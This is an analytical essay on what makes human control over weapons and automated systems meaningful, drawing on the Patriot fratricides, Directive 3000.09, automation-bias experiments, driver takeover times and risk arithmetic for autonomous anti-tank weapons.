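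The available evidence suggests that police firearms training doesn't predict performance in gunfights. Morrison and Vila (1998) reviewed the research in *Police Handgun Qualification* and found no clear predictive link between the two. Tactical Science, a newsletter on police research, summarises the details. A study of the Metro-Dade police in Florida found no relation between officers' qualifying scores and whether their shots hit. The chief firearms instructor of the New York police looked at shootings from the 1970s and could not find a "clear connection" either.

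Two departments are a small sample. Even if skill matters, we would expect a weak relation if nearly every armed officer has passed the test, because the records then contain few poor shooters to compare with the good ones. Morrison and Vila made a wider comparison, between trained departments and the New Orleans police of 1863 to 1889, who had no firearms training. About 15% of the New Orleans officers' bullets hit the intended target. Among trained departments from the 1970s to the 1990s, the rate ranged from 14% in Chicago to 38% in Los Angeles. Morrison and Vila call this comparison only suggestive, because the cities, periods and ways of counting all differ.

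Training may also produce less skill than people assume, even on the range. Tactical Science's *You Call That "Expert" Shooting?* describes a study in which Bill Lewinski and colleagues tested 247 recruits and students. According to The Truth About Guns, a firearms website, officers who had just finished their academy course were only 13% more accurate than novices at the distances where many police shootings happen.

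Tactical Science argues that range practice does not transfer to the street because the cues are different. On the range, the officer fires when a buzzer sounds or a target turns. In the street, the officer has to read a person's behaviour, move, talk and decide whether to fire. The newsletter goes too far in concluding that transfer between such different tasks "essentially does not exist", since knowing how to clear a jam is presumably useful anywhere. But because the cues differ, it is doubtful that a higher pass mark would help much. Some agencies now demand a perfect score, according to the trade article *Why Passing a Police Firearms Qualification May Not Mean Readiness*, but an officer can achieve one through practice without any experience of shooting at someone who moves.

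### When nobody can practise the real event

People who carry a concealed pistol for self-defence hardly ever find out how they shoot in a real confrontation, while police officers at least sometimes do. Vera (2023), in *Concealed Carry, Agency, and Attention in a Technocratic Context*, argues that people cannot actually practise armed defence against an attacker, apart from a few such as infantry soldiers. Carriers do practise shooting, but in safe conditions, unlike the attack they are preparing for.

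Vera takes a further point from the sociologist Jennifer Carlson, who interviewed gun carriers around Detroit. Hunters can see whether the animal falls, and target shooters can see where they hit the paper. Carriers can't check whether they could survive an attack until one comes, and then it is too late to train differently. Many imagine attacks instead. One instructor joked to Carlson that he had already killed a dozen people since they sat down. Imagining attacks is a poor way to learn marksmanship, because the shooter decides where an imagined shot lands.

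The National Rifle Association acknowledges in its course materials that no training can fully prepare someone to use a gun against a violent assailant. It also says that people who prepare will almost always fare better than people who don't. That may well be true, but without feedback it is hard to know which preparation helps.

Attacks are rare, but people can practise for rare events. Airline pilots seldom lose an engine, yet they train for it in simulators that respond to what they do. A realistic simulated attack could likewise show that someone freezes, draws too slowly or shoots a bystander, although everyone taking part knows that nobody will die. The LAPD reports using a virtual reality system for immersive scenarios. Vera's argument is therefore strongest against carriers who have only ever shot at paper targets. Such a carrier may control the pistol very well in an attack, but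 nobody has good grounds for saying so beforehand.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

Operators of an automated weapon also have to judge when the machine is wrong. The Patriot is an American air defence system whose radar and software track incoming objects and guide missiles against them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing the three men aboard the two aircraft.

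The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

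A British board of inquiry concluded that the crew were fully trained, but that their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on the threats particular to Iraq or on how to spot a false alarm. The board also found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the situation in Iraq, because they covered many types from around the world. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed as well. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

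In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. It said that the system operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when operators have no time to question it. But the war involved nine engagements with ballistic missiles and some 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft, so an object on the radar was far more likely to be a friendly aircraft than a missile. The panel wanted operators to be more involved, which it said would require new software and displays as well as new training.

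Of the four parts of trained control, the crew's handling was good, since they meant to launch a missile at the object on the screen and did. But they did not recognize the system's limits. Being taught to trust the software probably made this worse, because an operator who expects the classification to be right has no reason to look for signs that it is wrong.

The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, draws a narrower lesson. It cites studies of the Patriot shoot-downs as evidence that failures often result from operator error, and that better training and closer adherence to established procedures could prevent them. Better training might well have saved the Tornado, but closer adherence to procedure seems much less likely to have done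 so, because the Patriot crew acted largely as their training had prepared them to. "Operator error" is also an odd term for operators' trust in software that they have been taught to trust.

### What the Pentagon requires of operators

The same paper describes the training rules in Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, first issued in 2012. Before the military fields a system that uses autonomy in a new way, senior officials must determine that adequate training, procedures and doctrine exist. Before then, operators and commanders must also use them to learn how the system's autonomy works, and what it can and cannot do, under realistic conditions.

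US policy requires the officials who train and equip the forces to certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. The stated purpose is for operators to exercise appropriate judgment, which the policy distinguishes from control, and to use the system with care and within the law. Commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with its design, its testing and its operators' training. A commander who sends a crew trained to defend against ballistic missiles to guard a crowded air corridor would have trouble meeting that condition.

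The directive also requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give traceable feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

These rules rightly require operators to learn the limits of the system's autonomy, which the Patriot crew had not learned well enough, and call for realistic conditions. However, the provisions that the United States quotes set no pass mark, minimum hours or interval for requalification. They require periodic review of the training material, but not of the operator's skill. An operator could therefore be certified after a demanding simulation or after a few hours of slides.

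The department reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the training rules in substance. The directive may change again. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July 2026 for updating the definitions. A Senate panel also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). An assessor who finds the directive cited in a claim of control should check which version the claimant used.

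### Training the user and training the thing used

A pistol cannot be trained, so "training" with a pistol always means training the shooter. With a police dog, it can mean training the handler or the dog. The handler learns to read the dog's posture, time commands and notice when the dog is too excited to obey, which increases the handler's control. Whose control the dog's training increases depends on what the dog learns.

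If a police dog learns to let go on command, whoever gives the command gains control. But the police department also chooses what the dog does without a command. A dog trained to "bite and hold" bites the person it finds and holds on until the handler calls it off. A dog trained to "bark and hold" barks at someone who stays still, and bites only if the person attacks or tries to escape. If the dog finds a man behind a shed while its handler is still climbing the fence, the department's choice largely determines what happens to him. Even when a dog is very well trained in either method, the handler may have little say in whether it bites.

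The developers of a machine-learning system influence how every copy behaves by choosing the training data and the results that training rewards. The user gains control only if training makes the system follow her instructions more reliably or makes its behaviour easier for her to predict. Suppose a company trains a translation program to soften insults. The program now does what the company wants, but a court interpreter who needs the exact wording has less control over it than before.

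Training the user can increase control without any change to the system. A radiologist who learns that a program tends to miss small tumours near the ribs will look there herself. If the developers later retrain the program, it may start to miss tumours somewhere else. Her knowledge would then be out of date, even if she had used the program every day.

Engineers can also redesign a system to make the user's training easier or less necessary. The United States mentions a military research project to build machine-learning systems that can explain their reasoning and convey how they will behave, which would help operators predict their behavior and understand their limits. It also describes an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The pilot cannot fly the aircraft for a few seconds, but the system does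 what he intends by keeping him alive. This works because practically every pilot wants to survive. A system that takes over for its users is much harder to build when they want different things.

### What evidence of skill to ask for

A certificate that says "trained" is of little use without a description of the test. An assessor should ask for the distances, lighting, time limits and targets, or their equivalents for other technologies, and compare them with the conditions of real use. The assessor should also check whether the test included cases in which the right response was to do nothing, and cases in which the machine was wrong. A Patriot crew that had practised only on real threats, for example, would have had no chance to show that it could recognise a false one.

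The number of trials also matters. An operator who succeeds in all of 20 trials could still have a true failure rate of nearly 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting a claim that the operator fails less than once in a hundred attempts takes about 300 trials without a failure, all in conditions like those of real use.

Skill fades, so the assessor needs to know when the operator last practised as well as when they were certified. A survey of police departments by Gregory Morrison, reported by Police1, found that nearly one in five gave officers at most one training scenario in a typical year. Morrison doubts that one or two scenarios a year can have much effect on performance in the field. For software, the date of the last update matters as much, since an operator may have practised last week on a version that behaves differently from today's.

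Evidence of performance under stress is the hardest to get. Records of real use are best where they exist, provided the assessor checks how many incidents a percentage is based on and whether a few of them largely determine it. If real use is too rare, the next best evidence is unannounced exercises that are realistic enough for people to fail. A claimant who reports that nobody has ever failed should have to explain how hard the exercise was.

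## Judging whether a person really decides

An operator who passes every test of skill can still leave the choice to someone or something else, for example by approving strikes reflexively. The United States uses this example to separate judgment from control, and its 2018 working paper also describes the reverse case. If software takes over an operator's basic tasks, the operator does less with the weapon but has more time to understand the wider situation, and so may judge better. The amount of manual work people do is therefore a poor measure of how much they decide.

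However, people may not use the time that software saves to exercise judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the American military used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps identify targets, in its war with Iran. Information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly reached them in minutes, and such systems were key to how the United States attacked thousands of targets in a short time. If commanders use the hours they save to handle more targets, they give each decision no more thought than before.

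### Five conditions for a decision

The householder in the earlier example stands at the door with a pistol while a stranger comes up the drive in the dark. We can see what her decision depends on by taking things away from her one at a time.

Suppose she is a sentry instead, with orders to fire at anyone who passes the gate. Someone else has already decided whether to shoot, and she judges only whether the stranger has passed the gate. She lacks *authority*, in the sense that the decision to shoot is not hers to make. (Authority in this sense differs from legal permission, since a burglar who picks up the pistol has no right to use it, but nobody has made the choice for him.) She could still decide to disobey, so orders reduce a decision without quite removing it.

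If she has her authority back but the shutters are closed, she can see only a lamp that turns red when a sensor detects someone outside. She can still choose whether to fire through the shutters. But the lamp looks the same for a burglar, a postman and her own son, so without more *information* she can only decide whether to trust the lamp.

If the stranger bursts in and reaches her within half a second, she may fire before she has worked out who he is. She then lacks *time*, though how much time a person needs depends on the question. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, which he may know about only from sensors and computers. An article on the legal website Just Security nevertheless counts this as meaningful control. Its standard is that operators make informed, conscious decisions, with enough information to ensure their actions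 are lawful, using tested weapons they have learned to operate. A pilot can make such a decision in seconds because he has thought about most of the question before taking off.

A woman might be aiming a pistol while someone holds a knife to her son and threatens to use it unless she shoots. She could physically lower the pistol, but hardly any parent would. She has no *live alternative*, meaning another option whose consequences she could bear. Much smaller burdens can have some of the same effect. If reviewers have to write a ten-page report for every rejection but only click a button for every approval, most will approve.

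Finally, her husband might be aiming a rifle from an upstairs window, determined to shoot the stranger whatever she decides. She can weigh the matter as carefully as she likes, but her choice has no *effect* on the outcome. An official who approves a strike after the missile has hit is in the same position.

### Guidance control

The operator who approves strikes by reflex may meet all five conditions. The screen shows what he needs to know, he has a minute to look at it, he is allowed to refuse, and a refusal would stop the strike. He has the opportunity to decide but does not use it. Philosophers of free will have worked out in some detail what using that opportunity would involve.

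Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they have guidance control over it. This requires that the mechanism leading to the action be the person's own and be moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is moderately responsive if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, a person acting from it would recognise and act on strong reasons to act differently, if there were any.

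Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, illustrate a failure to respond to reasons with an agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help. The agoraphobic agrees that going out would be right, and the danger is small, but the phobia makes it extremely difficult. A decision-making mechanism becomes a person's own when the person takes responsibility for it. People do this when they believe, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those choices. Someone acting under brainwashing fails this condition, but someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets it and cannot blame the coin for the result.

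To tell whether an operator exercises guidance control, an assessor has to change the reasons for or against pressing the button and see whether the decision changes. A single press is not enough evidence, because it could come from an operator who would have stopped if the screen had shown a school or from one who would not have noticed the school.

Fischer and Ravizza would dispute part of the five conditions. Suppose someone has secretly rigged the pistol to fire if the householder lowers it. She knows nothing about this, judges the stranger dangerous and shoots him, so the device never operates. She could not have prevented the shot, but she fired for her own reasons, and on their theory she can still be responsible for it. They call the power to bring about one outcome or another "regulative control", and guidance control does not require it.

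This may well be right about blame. But an assessor usually wants to know whether a person could stop a mistaken shot, and the rigged pistol would have fired whatever she chose. For that purpose, the person needs guidance control, a real alternative and an effect on the outcome.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend guidance control from a single mind to people who act through machines. They treat an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism by which someone acts, and replace Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions with ones they call tracking and tracing.

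*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. For example, a commander might use a camera system to check for children near a target. The system tracks the presence of children if it would report them if they were there and would not if they weren't. The commander's plans must then change with the report, and the weapon's behaviour must change with the plans.

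A good record does not prove that a system tracks the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, an operator who approves every recommendation has a perfect record as long as all the recommendations are right.

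The reasons may belong to a designer, a lawmaker or a commander rather than the operator, and they may be bad ones. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to carry out an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control, because it responds to what she wants.

*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects, and can also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. The same person must meet both requirements. A gunsmith who knows that a pistol sometimes fires when dropped, but considers safety the buyer's business, does not meet both. Neither does a buyer who accepts responsibility for the pistol but believes that it cannot go off by itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a similar example, in which programmers know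 a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, while the commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon.

### The thermostat objection

Wood thinks that tracking is too demanding a requirement for control. He imagines setting his office thermostat, which then heats or cools the room to keep it at 72°F (22°C). A colleague coming to a meeting has a medical condition that could make him ill in a cold room. This gives Wood a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat cannot detect that reason. Even so, it would be strange to deny that Wood controls the thermostat.

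To address the objection that a thermostat is automatic rather than autonomous, Wood imagines a smarter one that uses sensors and machine learning to keep the room at whatever temperature feels like 72°F to him. On the day of the visit he is wearing a thick sweater, so the device cools the room, which is bad for his colleague. He can change the setting only early in the morning, and he forgot about the visit. Wood concludes that he still controls the thermostat and has simply failed in a moral obligation. He adds that international law doesn't require weapons to track reasons either.

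Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could best reply that their condition applies to the whole system, which they define to include the human operators, and not just to the thermostat, as Wood assumes. Wood and his thermostat together can respond to the colleague's condition, since the room would have been warm if Wood had remembered it in the morning. Forgetting once does not rule out guidance control, which requires only moderate responsiveness. The condition also allows people to deal with some reasons by changing the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a driverless car that cannot interact safely with cyclists may still be under control if road designers give it a separate lane.

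If the colleague instead arrives unannounced at noon, when nobody can change the setting, Wood would presumably say that the person who set the thermostat in the morning still controls it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could say that he controlled the setting in the morning but does not control the temperature now, at least for this visitor. Both views could be right, as in the case of the man firing blindly into the air, because Wood means control of the device and they mean control of its results.

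This reply weakens Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's case against autonomous weapons. They argue that current robots cannot track the reasoning that the law of war requires, so a robot that starts attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment is not under meaningful human control. But if the commander is part of the system, the weapon doesn't have to track that reasoning by itself. The commander might do it by choosing where and when to use the weapon. They accept that future weapons might be under control in this way, so their remaining disagreement with Wood is largely about how much a commander can settle in advance.

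### How long drivers need to take over

Drivers of cars with conditional automation have the power to decide, but the automation makes that power hard to use. The car drives itself until it approaches a situation it cannot handle, then signals the driver, who may be watching a video, to take over. The "time budget" is the time between this signal and the point at which the automation reaches its limit.

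Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on the subject. They measure takeover time from the request to take over until the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%. One analysis they cite, covering 520 cases, found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a car designed for the average driver would give them too little time.

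Researchers commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over the car. Drivers respond in 2.72 seconds on average, but they can turn the wheel before understanding what is on the road, and Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers given seven seconds have low awareness of their situation. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports on 540 takeovers. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and press the takeover button, then another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. Together these averages slightly exceed seven seconds, so a typical driver in that experiment would have used the entire budget. At least one driver took more than 21 seconds to regain control after pressing the button.

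Giving drivers much more time is not a solution, because Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may take a very early takeover request for a false alarm. They found suggested time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. They recommend that the car predict how long the particular driver will need in the particular situation, then add a buffer. In the studies where they could calculate it, the suggested buffer averaged six seconds, more than twice the average takeover time.

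Some cars give drivers far less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles in situations where the automation let them drift out of their lane. One car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waited for the request would have had no time to act on it, despite having authority, an alternative and a working steering wheel. A manufacturer could still truthfully say that these drivers were free to take the wheel at any moment.

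### Following advice

Even people who have time to think may adopt a machine's answer. Researchers use the term *automation bias* for relying on an automated aid more than its reliability warrants, and *algorithm aversion* for rejecting such an aid despite evidence that one should rely on it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents judged whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten partly or heavily obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described either as having undergone "extensive testing and training"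 or as still being tested. Each recommendation was randomly assigned to be correct or incorrect.

Respondents changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

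These figures count all changes of mind, including sensible ones. In the practice rounds, the average respondent identified only 2.65 of the five aircraft correctly, hardly better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. People also deferred to humans as well as machines, and they switched most often for a human analyst whom the survey described as extensively tested.

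Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where respondents could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

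The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing responsiveness to reasons, because the cadets changed their behaviour when they had better grounds for trust.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right compared with 52% for the civilians, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar.

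Both groups kept their first answer after correct advice in about 45% of the trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates distrust, because the number of trials suggests that the analysis includes people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

Real distrust of a system's output can still be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

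Newer research looks at chatbots, which people can consult about almost anything. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave studied what they call cognitive surrender, which Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes as uncritically accepting an AI's answers in place of one's own reasoning. In preregistered experiments, participants solved problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which an answer that comes quickly to mind is usually wrong. They did much better when the AI gave accurate answers than when it gave faulty ones. The standardised difference (Cohen's *h*) was 0.81, about as large as a rise from 50% to 86% correct.

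The pattern persisted when participants were put under time pressure, though this changed how well they did overall, and when they were paid for each correct answer and given feedback. Using the AI also made them more confident, even when it had led them into an error. Asking reviewers whether they feel they are making the decisions is therefore a poor way to find out whether they are.

### Why a count of overrides is not enough

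Organisations that want to show that their staff really decide often report how many of a system's recommendations the staff reject. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. One reviewer rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 5 of the 90 right ones. Another, choosing at random, rejects 1 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones.

| | Discriminating reviewer | Random reviewer |
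|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 8 of 10 (0.80) | 1 of 10 (0.10) |
| Right recommendations rejected | 5 of 90 (0.056) | 9 of 90 (0.10) |
| Difference between the two rates | 0.74 | 0 |
| Total overrides | 13 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations among those approved | 2 of 87 (2.3%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |

The totals, 13 and 10, are similar, and the random reviewer could match the other by rejecting three more recommendations at random. But the random reviewer achieves nothing, because a tenth of the recommendations were wrong before the review and a tenth of the approved ones are wrong after it. A count of overrides therefore does not show that anyone is deciding. The difference between the rejection rates for wrong and correct recommendations, which statisticians call Youden's index, distinguishes the two reviewers.

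The index has limits too. A reviewer who rejects everything the software marks as "low confidence" might score well without understanding a single case. A conscientious reviewer might score zero because the file doesn't give her the information to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Ten wrong recommendations are also too few to estimate a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If she catches 8 of the 10, the 95% confidence interval for her long-run rate is about 44% to 97%.

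To calculate the index, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong, and in real use nobody may ever find out. One solution is to plant some wrong recommendations among the real ones, with a safeguard that stops anyone from acting on them. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Planted cases also let an assessor change one reason at a time, for example by adding a school to the picture, and see whether the reviewer's answer changes.

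### Extending the will or handing it over

Wood draws a different distinction, between systems that extend a user's will and systems to which the user hands over that will. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square, knows what a weapon can and cannot recognise, and launches it for that purpose. Wood holds that the weapon extends the soldier's will, even if nobody can recall it after launch. Borrowing terms from Sean Welsh, he says the soldier is in the policy loop but not the firing loop.

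Wood's main example of handing over the will is software that recommends targets. The recommendation arrives before the human has formed a view, and it influences all their later thinking. People may also believe that the software has taken in more information than they could. Analysts who simply defer to it become what Wood calls "meat-robots pressing buttons", even though the software cannot fire anything itself. If he is right, a human in the loop can have less control than one who launched a weapon and walked away.

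Wood calls this a difference in kind, but the contrast is more convincing between ways of using a system than between types of system. He accepts that design and training affect whether a decision aid makes someone a better judge or a cog in a machine, and the same is true of weapons. A tired officer who launches a weapon on its default settings, because the unit always does, has handed over about as much of the decision as the analyst has.

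A person can take advice without giving up control. A marksman may apply her spotter's correction for the wind on every shot without checking it, because she cannot watch the wind and the target at once. She relies on the spotter to judge the wind, but she still decides whether to shoot. If the spotter tells her when to shoot and at whom, and she obeys without knowing why, she no longer decides, like the person with the earpiece who fires whenever a voice says "now".

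She might even defer to him about the target and still keep some control. Suppose she knows from his record that he identifies people better than she does in poor light, and she would stop listening if he contradicted what she could plainly see. Her deference then responds to reasons, and it is her own, much as the result of a coin toss belongs to the person who chose to toss the coin. Wood himself cites Fritz (2024), who defends deferring to highly reliable decision aids.

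Such deference is hard to keep responsive, however. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more over-reliance errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. So people have more reason to follow a better adviser, but are less likely to notice its mistakes. One precaution is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the recommendation, as in the aircraft experiments. This takes longer, but reviewers whose answer differs from the recommendation at least know that they have a decision to make.

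## Judging decisions made before the system acts

Suppose a householder clamps a loaded shotgun to a chair facing her back door, runs a cord from the door handle to the trigger, and goes to bed. If somebody opens the door while she is asleep, the gun fires. She chose the door, the height of the barrel and the hours when the cord is in place, and she could have left the gun in the safe. But she makes no decision when the door opens, so the gun would fire even if the person coming in were her son, home early from university.

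Wood borrows two terms from Sean Welsh. Welsh defines the *policy loop* as "the definition of the policy rules that the autonomous weapon mechanically follows". The *firing loop* is the execution of those rules when the weapon fires. Someone who sets the rules but takes no part in the firing is in the policy loop and outside the firing loop. Wood argues that human control depends on the policy loop, so a person can control a weapon that nobody can recall.

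Whether the householder has decisional control depends on the hour. At eleven, when she ties the cord, the choice is hers, she has plenty of time and an alternative, and what she does will affect what happens. She lacks only information about who will open the door, and by the time that information exists, she is asleep. She therefore decides that the gun will fire at anyone who opens the back door before morning, but not whom it will shoot. She comes closer to deciding that too as she narrows down who could open the door, for example by connecting the cord only on nights when her son is abroad.

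### Limits a deployer can set

Someone who deploys an autonomous weapon has several ways to limit what it can do. Hardware limits are the most dependable, because they hold even if the software fails. Wood's examples are a weapon with a single grenade, which cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles, which cannot attack a city fifty miles away.

Limits on where and when the weapon operates can keep it away from civilians, although they do not improve its ability to tell a civilian from a soldier. The deployer chooses an area and a period in which it expects to find enemies and few civilians. A timer, for example, might switch the weapon off an hour after launch.

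The target profile is the description an object must match before the weapon engages it, such as "heavy, loud and shaped like a tank on radar". A deployer can add a list of markings that rule out a strike. The profile can include only what sensors can measure, so it can specify "tank of a type that only the enemy uses" but not "enemy".

Recognition software typically scores how well each object matches a target, and the deployer sets the sensor threshold, which is the minimum score for a strike. A higher threshold spares more civilian vehicles but lets more tanks escape. The deployer can also require several sensors to agree. Wood points out that this can be self-defeating, since a tank may barely shake soft ground, and a weapon that requires confirmation from its seismic sensor might never fire. On such ground, the deployer might sensibly switch that sensor off.

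### The anti-tank weapon and the bulldozers

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can reliably tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. He thinks using it near an active construction site would probably be unacceptable. But a commander could send it where there are no such vehicles, or at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still deployed.

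He gives no figures, but invented ones can show how much these limits achieve. Let *A* be the area the weapon searches, *d* the number of civilian heavy vehicles per square kilometre, and *p* the chance that the weapon mistakes such a vehicle for a tank and strikes it. If the weapon comes across every vehicle in the area once, the expected number of mistaken strikes is *A* × *d* × *p*.

| Limits | Area (km²) | Civilian heavy vehicles per km² | Chance of mistaking each | Expected mistaken strikes |
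|---|---|---|---|---|
| By day | 20 | 0.5 | 10% | 1 |
| By day, higher threshold | 20 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.2 |
| By day, smaller area | 5 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.25 |
| At night | 20 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.02 |

By day there are ten civilian vehicles in the area, and the weapon will on average hit one of them. The chance that it hits at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Waiting until night cuts the expected number of hits by a factor of fifty, to 0.02, without any change to the weapon. With these figures, a commander who attacks by day can only cut it to 0.05, even by combining the higher threshold with the smaller area.

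An expected 0.02 mistaken strikes per launch means roughly one mistaken strike in fifty launches. A unit that launches the weapon a hundred times should expect two. So a commander who quotes only the figure for a single launch may describe that launch accurately but give a misleading impression of the campaign.

Adding sensors reduces *p* less when the sensors tend to make the same mistakes. If two sensors each mistake a bulldozer for a tank 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But the errors of this weapon's sensors are unlikely to be independent, because a bulldozer, like a tank, is heavy, loud and made of metal. If the radar mistakes a vehicle for a tank, the microphone may well do so too. An ordinary camera would help more, since it could show the blade on the front, and Wood suggests adding one where tanks and civilian machines are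 likely to mix. However, fog or smoke could block the camera's view.

Wood holds that a commander who launches at night, knowing that the weapon might still hit a bulldozer, controls the weapon even if it does hit one. He compares her to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, aware that there might be civilians inside. The comparison supports part of his claim, because people can decide to take a risk. However, a grenade goes off within seconds, so what the soldier knew when he threw it is almost certainly still true when it explodes. The anti-tank weapon searches for an hour, during which the facts the commander relied on may change.

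### What the calculation leaves out

Suppose the commander launches the weapon at ten at night, with the timer set for eleven, and a ceasefire begins at half past ten. The expected number of mistaken strikes is still 0.02, because the formula counts only civilian vehicles that the weapon takes for tanks. After that, the weapon correctly identifies every tank in the area, but the commander no longer wants to hit any of them. The weapon is still following her policy, which she has no way to withdraw.

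Other changes have the same effect. A tank crew may climb out and surrender, the commander's own side may capture a tank, or a family may take shelter beside one. Such changes are more likely on longer missions. If they happen randomly at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one in *t* hours is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). At one change per thousand hours, the chance is 0.1% for a mission of one hour and 51% for a mission of thirty days. Anti-tank mines can stay active for years after a war ends, which leaves much more time for such changes. Wood nonetheless mentions them as an example of weapons that people can use responsibly without direct control.

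The formula's inputs may also be wrong. Farmers often work through the night at harvest time. If that raises the night-time density from 0.01 to 0.2 vehicles per square kilometre, the expected number of mistaken strikes rises from 0.02 to 0.4. The 10% error rate is also an average. The weapon might always misidentify one model of bulldozer and never misidentify nine others. If the local quarry uses that one model, the error rate there is 100%.

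Even with accurate risk estimates, the commander must judge whether the launch is worth the risk. A 2% chance of killing a bulldozer driver may be acceptable if ten tanks are about to overrun a town, but not if two tanks are guarding an empty road. An assessor can look for evidence that she made this judgment by asking whether she chose the limits for this mission or accepted the default settings, and whether she would have chosen differently if the map had shown a quarry. An assessor should also ask what new information would make her want to recall the weapon, how likely it is to arrive before the timer runs out, and whether anyone could act on it.

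A radio link would let her recall the weapon, which would put her on the loop unless the enemy jammed the signal. She would then have to decide in advance whether the weapon should carry on or stop if it lost contact.

### The dispute over individual attacks

Article 36 and Human Rights Watch hold that limits set beforehand, however careful, are not enough. They want people to control each attack as it happens. In a 2016 report that Wood quotes, Human Rights Watch wrote that humans should control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations", and that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could effectively guarantee this.

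The law of war requires commanders to judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Both answers depend on circumstances that may not exist yet when someone launches a weapon. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If nobody is watching, this can hardly become apparent, and nobody could cancel the attack anyway.

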